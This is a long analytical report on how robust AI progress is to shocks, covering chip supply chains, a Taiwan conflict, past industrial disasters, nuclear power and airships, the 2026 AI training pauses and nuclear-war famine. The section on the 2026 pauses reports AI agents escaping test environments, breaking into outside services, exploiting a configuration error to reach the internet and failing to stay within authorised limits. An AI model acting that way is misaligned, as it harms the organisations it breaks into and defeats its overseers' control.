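Most of the growth in the computing used to train leading AI models comes from bigger budgets. That computing has grown fivefold a year while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4-fold a year.

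Chip sales show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose fivefold, while performance per dollar rose about 2.3-fold. If budgets were flat, the computing power sold each quarter would still grow exponentially, but it would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

Performance per dollar depends less directly on spending, but it rises unevenly. It grew by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since progress can nearly stop for a year or more during a boom, a shock that delayed one generation of chips by a few months would be hard to detect. The average doubling time of 1.7 years (about 20 months) is longer than the 16 months Kurzweil gave in 2024, though the two series differ.

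Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing a task needs as methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it from the price of using open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. It then divides out the falling price of hardware to isolate the contribution of better methods. Estimates of algorithmic progress are often about threefold a year, faster than chips improve. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, so this trend also depends on the growing supply of computing.

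The Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen in a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially, by a factor of about seven a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon does not reliably show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then. No simple formula links either trend to spending, but larger training runs account for much of the improvement in AI, so both would probably slow if budgets stopped growing.

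### What a new AI chip needs

Engineers first use design software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell about three quarters of this software. In May 2025 the United States told them to stop selling to Chinese customers, then reversed the order about five weeks later. Software that a customer has already installed usually keeps working for a while, so an interruption at this step does damage slowly.

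The factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and directs it with mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss supplies. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips, and there is no substitute for ASML's machines in making the newest generations.

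Most companies that design AI chips pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC has over 70 per cent of the market for outsourced chipmaking, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*. Market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that every leading AI chip passes through TSMC's factories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97 per cent, which The Spokesman-Review describes as slightly above industry estimates.

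Samsung and Intel come closest to replacing TSMC, but a chip designed for one company's factory needs extensive design changes before another company can make it. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona and is planning or building around 25 new factories. Taiwan's share could fall if enough of those are outside Taiwan, though not within a year or two.

The finished processor goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC and Intel offer competing versions of this packaging. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* notes that a shortage of packaging can delay deliveries even when the chips are ready.

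Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the most advanced high-bandwidth memory in large volumes. SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, produce about two thirds of the world's memory of all kinds, according to IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026). Memory shortages can also delay the use of other parts. In 2026, TechSpot's *Tsmc articles* reported that TSMC was holding $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors while Apple and its assemblers tried to secure enough memory.

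Some chipmaking materials come from very few places. Two companies at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, mine most of the world's purest quartz, which manufacturers make into crucibles for melting silicon. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of an insulating film used in processor packages. Helium, which cools wafers and machines, comes from a handful of countries, and Qatar normally produces about a third of it.

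Chip factories also need uninterrupted electricity. A 13-minute power cut at a memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, in June 2019 disrupted production for about a month. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips in January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

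All this requires capital, and TSMC alone planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Investment on that scale makes sense only if customers keep buying. Wong warns that chipmakers would quickly notice if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs or because AI developers held back new models. A financial crash could therefore slow the growth of AI computing without damaging any factories.

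Because a chip needs all of these steps, the risks add up. To use invented figures, if seven steps each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a long stoppage, the chance of at least one in any year would be 13 per cent. Stocks and spare capacity make a stoppage less harmful, but only until they run out.

### How the industry came through recent shocks

The table lists five disruptions. The sales figures cover the whole chip industry, so serious trouble in one part of it might not show up in them.

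| Shock | What the industry lost | How long the worst lasted | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tōhoku earthquake, March 2011 | Plants making about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers | Weeks to months | Chip sales up 0.4% in 2011 |
| Chip shortage, 2020–2023 | Little capacity, but demand outran supply | About two years | Chip sales up 26% in 2021 |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking | Many months | Chip sales up 3% in 2022 |
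| Spruce Pine flood, September 2024 | Most of the purest quartz | About two weeks | Chip sales up 19% in 2024 |
| Helium shortage, 2026 | About 30% of the world's helium | More than seven months | Wafer shipments up 13% on the year in the third quarter |

The Tōhoku earthquake also closed a factory at Naka where Renesas made many of the world's controller chips for cars. Carmakers and suppliers sent hundreds of engineers to help, and the company restarted production in June and returned to its earlier supply by about the end of September. The recovery was quick because most of Japan's industry still worked and could concentrate on one factory.

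Unlike the physical disasters in the table, the chip shortage that began in 2020 arose from changes in demand. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic started, and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of computers and phones. When car sales revived, carmakers could not get enough chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that they made 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 as a result, yet the world made more chips that year than ever before. Chip sales fell by about 8 per cent in 2023, mainly because buyers had stocked up and demand weakened. None of the disasters in the table coincided with so large a fall.

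The Russian invasion of Ukraine stopped two firms that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which is used in the lasers of older lithography machines. Prices rose many times over, but chipmakers had stocks, recycled more of the gas and found other suppliers, partly because a price rise in 2014 had prompted them to prepare. At Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a major source of the high-purity quartz used in chipmaking, the 2024 flood damaged roads and power lines more than the mines, and production began again within weeks.

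The helium shortage is the most severe test so far of whether losing a material could interrupt computing. Iranian strikes halted production at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex in early March 2026, and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped shipments out of the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported price rises of 40 to 100 per cent and warned that factories were weeks away from being affected. Repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, and one American supplier told a customer to expect at most half the helium it normally needs each month.

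Taiwan looked especially exposed to the helium shortage. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). *Helium is way more important than you might think* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the shortage was continuing in October.

But output kept growing. Shipments of silicon wafers, by area, were 13.4 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association. TSMC's sales rose 41 per cent over the same period (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*), and world chip sales rose 24 per cent in a single quarter (ПРАЙМ, *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%*, 2026). Sales in dollars also rise when shortages push up prices,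 so the wafer figure is the better guide to output.

The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Early in the war, SK Hynix said it had varied suppliers and enough helium in stock. Chipmakers may also have outbid other users, since helium makes up little of a chip's cost. The figures don't measure how many more chips the industry would have made with a normal helium supply, and a five-year shortage may do more damage than a seven-month one.

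None of the five shocks obviously changed the long-term trend in computing. Hard disks are an exception. In the autumn of 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's drives. Shipments fell by nearly 30 per cent in one quarter, and the price of storage took about two years to return to its earlier level. The price would normally have fallen in that time, so the floods seem to have delayed progress by about two years. The delay happened because the floods hit the factories themselves. Buyers can get a scarce gas or mineral by paying more, but they couldn't replace a flooded factory that way.

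### A war or blockade over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan would disrupt material supplies, chip production and trade at the same time. Bombs might destroy the chip factories, but a blockade could stop production even if the factories were undamaged, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and much of its equipment.

Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports the worst case, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States intervenes. World output would fall by $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent, in the first year, compared with a fall of about 3 per cent in 2020. Output would fall by 40 per cent in Taiwan and 23 per cent in South Korea. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the study also projects losses of 14.7 per cent for Japan, 11 per cent for China and 6.6 per cent for the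 United States.

A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry concluded that losing Taiwanese chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. Counting only industries that use the chips, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a year-long blockade would cost about $1.6 trillion in revenue, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*.

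The damage would depend heavily on how well firms could manage without the missing chips. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, described in The Columbian, assumed that manufacturers would cut production in line with their chip supply. It projected that output of smartphones and similar products would fall by 60 per cent in a blockade and by 85 per cent in a war, when chips from South Korea would also become scarce. The estimate ignores stocks and substitutes, so it probably overstates the early losses. But its figures cover only the first year and leave out the longer delay to technology, which is the main question here.

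Estimates of the delay to AI are few and rough. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report estimating that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion suggesting that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The figures differ so much partly because a rival could learn to make equally good chips long before the world could make as many as it did before. The writer describes the post's own analysis as mostly speculation and asks for proper modelling.

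The post also reports that a prediction market put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The writer thought the first figure a little high. Such markets reward accurate political forecasts, but their traders have never had an invasion of Taiwan to learn from.

The length of the delay depends on how fast sales of AI computing grow after they fall. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which the United States and China are left with domestic chips amounting to a tenth or less of the former world market. If sales of AI computing fell to a tenth and then grew 2.5-fold a year, as they do now, they would pass their prewar level after two and a half years, and every later level would come that much late. If they instead grew by 50 per cent a year, roughly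 the rate that better chips would allow with flat spending, regaining the prewar level would take 5.7 years, and the gap with the old path would keep widening.

The slower recovery seems more likely. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production there only at the end of 2024, in peacetime and with help from Taiwan. After a war, every chipmaker would want ASML's machines at once, and some of TSMC's most experienced engineers might be dead or out of reach. Governments would probably spend far more than they do now, which could shorten the delay, but it would still take time to train people and make the mirrors for ASML's machines.

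China's own industry would give the world some protection, because part of it does not depend on TSMC, but it is still small at the high end. A data centre that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing, and the war could damage Chinese factories too.

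### How far could AI advance on surviving hardware?

A war confined to Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, but it would leave most AI data centres running because most of them are elsewhere. A full-scale nuclear war could destroy both data centres and chip factories. A long failure of power grids could leave the chips intact but unusable until the electricity returned.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. Large cloud companies usually write servers off over five or six years, but they replace many working servers because newer ones are better. If no newer servers were available, owners would keep using the old ones until they broke.

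Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors in 2024. Faults in the processors and their memory caused 220 of them. If every such fault had ruined a processor, about 9 per cent of the processors would be lost in a year at that rate. Many such faults can be repaired, so the true rate of loss is probably lower in the first years, though it could rise as the chips age. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, 59 per cent of the processors would remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten.

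Better algorithms could more than make up for those losses. Multiplying the stock of chips by algorithmic efficiency gives a rough measure of effective computing. If both triple each year, effective computing grows ninefold a year. If new chips stop arriving and 10 per cent of the old ones fail each year, but efficiency still triples, it grows 2.7-fold a year. After five years, effective computing would be about 140 times as large, an increase that would have taken 2.3 years at the earlier pace.

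This is an optimistic case, because efficiency would probably improve more slowly. Researchers would have to divide a fixed amount of computing among experiments, training and paying customers. Some methods also show their full advantage only in very large models, and developers could not keep making models larger. If efficiency grew by 50% each year instead of tripling, effective computing would rise only about 4.5 times in five years, an increase that would take about eight months at the earlier pace.

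A developer could still train somewhat larger models by pooling the surviving chips. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, at most a tenth of the world's stock, and the leading developers use only part of that stock. But even a training run ten times larger would equal only 17 months of growth at the recent rate. Combining chips from many sites would also require fast networks between them, and other users would have to give up their share.

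Recent data suggest how much existing chips might still gain. The world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of the difference may come from new hardware better suited to this work, in which case existing chips would miss part of the gain.

Computing hardware also needs spare parts. Power supplies and cooling pumps wear out, and large hard disks use sealed helium to reduce drag. Operators could strip some machines to repair others, which would extend a data centre's life but reduce its size. Existing chips could probably support useful AI for about a decade after production stopped, but they could not support growth like that of the past decade.

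### Would AI researchers make progress more resilient?

AI systems now do a growing amount of research work, so the loss of human researchers might matter less than it did when Germany dismissed its scientists in the 1930s. Epoch AI estimates that the use of coding agents at OpenAI, valued at the company's public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Greater use is also weak evidence of how much faster researchers make discoveries.

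The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose similarly, from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, though only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. METR's test results also call for caution, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and AI systems do worse on messier ones. Human researchers still seem hard to replace in deciding what to study and whether a result is sound.

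Suppose that research output is proportional to P^a C^(1−a), where P is the number of researchers, C is the computing they use and a is how much the work depends on people. The values below are invented. If a is 0.8, a disaster that kills half the researchers cuts output to 57 per cent of its former level, while one that destroys half the computing cuts it to 87 per cent. If AI takes over much of the work and a falls to 0.2, losing half the researchers cuts output to 87 per cent, and losing half the computing cuts it to 57 per cent.

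AI would therefore make research better able to survive a pandemic and less able to survive a blockade of Taiwan or a failure of power grids. Losing computing would slow research in two ways, because the same chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers. The formula is optimistic because it allows people and computing to replace each other quite easily. If every experiment needs a minimum amount of computing, extra researchers, whether human or AI, would help very little.

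AI makes knowledge safer in one respect. A leading scientist takes decades to train, but an operator can copy a model in hours and store it in many countries. Open-weight models already provide some of this protection because anyone can keep a copy. In tests of cyber skills, the best open-weight model trails the leading closed models by six to seven months. A disaster that destroyed every leading AI company might therefore set back AI's cyber skills by less than a year, if enough computers survived to run the copies.

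Computing still depends on people to replace failed parts, repair power lines after storms, and run chip factories, each of which needs thousands of specialists. These workers can use AI for advice, but most of the work is physical and AI cannot yet do it. If a pandemic killed a tenth of the population, AI might fill many of the gaps in software research, but absences at a few power plants or suppliers could still shut down the computers it runs on.

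## Can a disaster halt a technology by changing what people allow?

A war over Taiwan would take away the means to make advanced chips, whereas an accident could leave every factory and laboratory intact but persuade governments, firms or voters to stop using them. Accidents helped end passenger airship travel and led to the closure of working nuclear reactors in Germany and Japan, yet air travel kept growing despite hundreds of crashes. The outcome seems to depend mainly on what people would lose by giving the technology up. AI companies halted some of their own training in 2026 after AI systems broke into outside computers, but the halts were too short to show in the long-term trends.

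### Kurzweil's argument from competition

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that to stop the advance of machine intelligence, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He drew on his experience selling speech-recognition software, where each slightly better version sold more copies. His company could still sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price, but it couldn't give away the one before that. Competitors that fell behind went out of business. He thinks technology advances through millions of small steps like these, each with its own economic justification.

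This describes markets well where buyers choose freely and a faulty product harms few people besides the buyer. It applies less well to a power station, which needs a government licence and can endanger people who never bought its electricity. Competition can also work against a technology if a rival is cheaper. Competition makes it likely that someone will keep improving ocean travel or electricity supply, but it does not protect any particular way of providing them.

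### Nuclear power after three accidents

In the 1950s, American supporters of nuclear power hoped it would become "too cheap to meter" (Brookings, *Three Strikes and Out?*, 2016). A New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant in 1963. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but American utilities then ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years.

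In a working paper, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) conclude that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics, but the timing suggests that it was not the main cause of the halt. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report that 40 per cent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities needed fewer new plants.

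Costs were also rising before the accident. A post in *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn't lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*, a thread on an alternate-history forum, quotes figures for 48 reactors that were started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Over those five years of construction starts, their cost roughly tripled, from $600–$900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–$2,500, not counting interest during construction.

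Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that costs rose even further, to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, for plants completed after the accident. Plants finished in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build, but later ones often took 150 to 200. The accident probably explains part of this, because regulators demanded changes to plants that were already half built. But weak demand also gave utilities less reason to hurry, and the two causes cannot be separated using American data alone.

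Other countries provide a better comparison. France built its standard 900-megawatt reactors through the late 1970s and early 1980s, typically in 65 to 90 months, and their cost rose only modestly. South Korea has built reactors steadily since the 1980s. Pielke quotes an estimate that new ones there cost $2,000–$4,000 per kilowatt, compared with close to $10,000 for one completed recently in the US state of Georgia. Both governments knew about Three Mile Island, and both countries had little oil or gas of their own. South Korea's low costs also fit an experience curve, in which costs fall as a country keeps building similar plants.

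The Korean figures are disputed. Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the trends varied greatly by country and period. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler responded in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Independently verified costs for South Korea are still largely missing. Construction times are easier to check, and South Korea has built faster than the world median since 1990.

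The later accidents had clearer political effects. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors and has restarted only some of them. Construction costs can't explain these closures, because the plants already existed.

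But at Chernobyl itself, the authorities kept the undamaged reactors running, the last of them until 2000, because they needed the electricity. The accident also coincided with a collapse in oil prices, which made new reactors less attractive. The number of reactors started each year worldwide had peaked in 1976, before any of the three accidents.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is a small test of the two explanations. Its owner could not restart it until 1985, six years after the accident at the neighbouring reactor. It then ran until September 2019, when the owner closed it 15 years before its licence expired. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists historically low gas prices and weak growth in electricity demand among the reasons for the wider decline in American nuclear capacity. In 2024 the owner decided to reopen the plant after Microsoft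 agreed to buy its electricity for data centres. The accident therefore kept this reactor shut for six years, while market conditions led its owner to close it in 2019 and later to decide to reopen it.

Nuclear power's record is worse than Kurzweil's argument suggests. The world's reactors produced barely more electricity in 2024 than in 2006. Competition did not prevent this standstill, and cheap gas probably contributed to it. But engineers did not lose the technology. American plants ran at under 60 per cent of their capacity around 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Construction moved to Asia, and China accounts for half of the reactors recently connected to a grid, according to McKinsey's *Nuclear power a renaissance in the making*.

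### Airships and airliners

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. Passenger airship services ended within weeks, although an older German airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, had flown more than a million miles without killing a passenger. The Zeppelin company wanted to replace flammable hydrogen with helium, but the United States controlled the helium supply and refused to sell the company any. Germany scrapped its last two large airships in 1940.

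Without the *Hindenburg* fire, airplanes would probably still have replaced passenger airships, only later. Pan American's flying boats began carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939, two years after the fire. They crossed the Atlantic in about a day, while the *Hindenburg* had needed two or three.

Airliners crashed far more often, and governments responded with investigations and rules. In 1954 two British Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up in the air. The authorities grounded the aircraft, and engineers traced the failures to metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958, just as Boeing's 707 entered service. Britain lost its lead, but jet travel spread rapidly. In the United States, a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people and led Congress to create a new aviation regulator.

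Airlines carried about 31 million passengers in 1950 and more than four billion in 2019. Between the 1970s and the early 2020s, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell by more than 90 percent. Regulation surely made new aircraft slower and more expensive to develop, but it also made people more willing to fly.

### Why some technologies survive their accidents

After an accident, people will generally keep using a technology if its advantage over the next best alternative is greater than the burden added by new safety rules and public fear. Airships were abandoned because they had less and less advantage over aeroplanes. Nuclear power offered more in France and South Korea, which had to import most of their fuel, than in the United States, which had plenty of coal and later cheap gas. Aeroplanes had no substitute for crossing an ocean in a day.

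The size of s depends partly on how easily engineers can find and fix a fault. Airlines flew many copies of each model, so investigators could find a fault after one crash and have it fixed on every aircraft of that type. American utilities, by contrast, had built reactors to many different designs, and each change could delay a plant that was already costing millions of dollars a month.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, fits this account. Noise rules kept it from flying at supersonic speed over most land, which limited the value of its speed. One crashed near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people. Modified Concordes returned to service the next year, but the airlines retired them in 2003 as costs rose and passenger numbers fell. The fastest ocean crossing available to travellers then became longer, so performance can decline even in a competitive industry if customers won't pay for it.

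By this reasoning, AI is now more like airplanes than airships. It is valuable to many firms, no rival technology does the same work as cheaply, and developers can copy a software fix to every machine. But the comparison could fail if the first serious AI accident killed millions, because fear might then outweigh almost any benefit. Aviation regulators also had many small crashes to learn from before anyone built a jumbo jet.

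### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then halted some of their work.

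| Company | What it halted | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on its latest models for release | Summer, announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | External cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Summer, disclosed 31 August | Several weeks for the training |
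| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, of its next model | November to January at the earliest | At least six weeks |

None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued in August, though the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. If the supply of AI computing keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, that overhead amounts to a delay of about ten weeks.

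The September halt began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet during these exercises. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

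By contrast, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay to pretraining. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security and more reliable behaviour before training a more capable model. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if it is dissatisfied with its safeguards in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

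Outsiders can do little to check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company released new models on 9 November as its next training run was delayed. But it accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

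### Calls for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

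These statements count against the strongest reading of Kurzweil's argument, since companies in fierce competition have chosen to give up some speed. But competition also limits how much one company can achieve alone, because if the leading developer stops, the best available AI stops improving only until a rival catches up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt in the United States alone might therefore delay progress at the frontier by about a year at most, unless Chinese developers depend on American advances.

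A joint slowdown could last longer, but competition law may prevent it. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that rivals that agree to slow down might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. If he is right about the time needed, companies' measures so far are far too small.

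A repeated wait could slow progress more than a single pause. Anthropic is testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities for 14 days after training, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after large advances. If each generation of models takes six months and all progress depends on having the newest one, a 14-day wait would cut the growth rate by about 7 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by 25 to 33 per cent. The actual slowdown would be lasting but smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

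### Has AI progress slowed?

None of the main AI trends has clearly slowed since the first pauses, but an effect this small would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a six-week delay to the whole industry would leave it 1.6 points lower than it would have been without the delay. METR's time horizon would be about 20 per cent shorter, but METR cannot measure the longest horizons reliably enough to detect that difference. Other companies kept training during each pause, so the effect on the best available models was probably even smaller.

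Anthropic's delay to pretraining can't have affected any released model yet, because training and testing take months. UA.News cites a view that the effects may become visible in the second half of 2027 if the pause continues past January. Sales of advanced chips were still rising rapidly in the quarter when OpenAI first paused. If companies lose confidence that regulators will let them use larger models, spending on new data centres will probably fall well before any test of AI capabilities shows a slowdown.

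## Would technology recover from a collapse of civilisation?

OpenAI resumed training 11 days after it stopped, because its staff, computers and suppliers were still there. After a collapse of civilisation, in which most of the world loses its states, industry and large-scale trade, survivors would have to rebuild all three. Recovery would then depend on whether enough people survived, whether farming and states returned, whether industry returned, and whether progress regained its former speed. Enough people would very probably survive even the worst disasters researchers have modelled, and many of them would know how to farm. Industry would probably return too, but it could take centuries or millennia, and advanced chips would be among the last products to reappear.

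### Famine after a nuclear war

The most detailed projections of a global catastrophe concern nuclear war. Bombs dropped on cities start fires, which may carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight and cool the ground for about ten years. Climate, crop and fishery models give these estimates of the resulting famine.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
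|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The 5.3 billion people are about 80 per cent of the 2010 population of the countries covered. In that war, cropland cools by almost 15°C at worst, and the main crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories after three to four years.

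The models assume that countries stop trading food and eat their stocks in the first year, and that nobody switches to hardier crops, builds greenhouses or turns to new foods such as seaweed. Cooperation could save many lives. If people ate all the crops that now go to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone in the 47-million-tonne case, though not in the largest one. But the models also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

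Scientists disagree more about how much soot would rise so high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and no nuclear winter followed. When they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, it produced about as much cooling as in earlier studies. The dispute is therefore mainly about the fires, and *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also attributes it to each group's assumptions about the soot and the type of fire.

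The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped too soon. Reisner's group tested more fuel loads in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* and argued that the simulated winds were light enough for a firestorm, but accepted the point about clouds.

The climate effects of a regional nuclear war could depend on how much fuel burns. In the simulations in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), soot has no effect on average global climate if 10 kilograms of fuel burn per square metre. If 160 kilograms per square metre burn in a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface, but the effect lasts only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

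The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. It proposed that future studies of a large war assume 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the table, because countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them.

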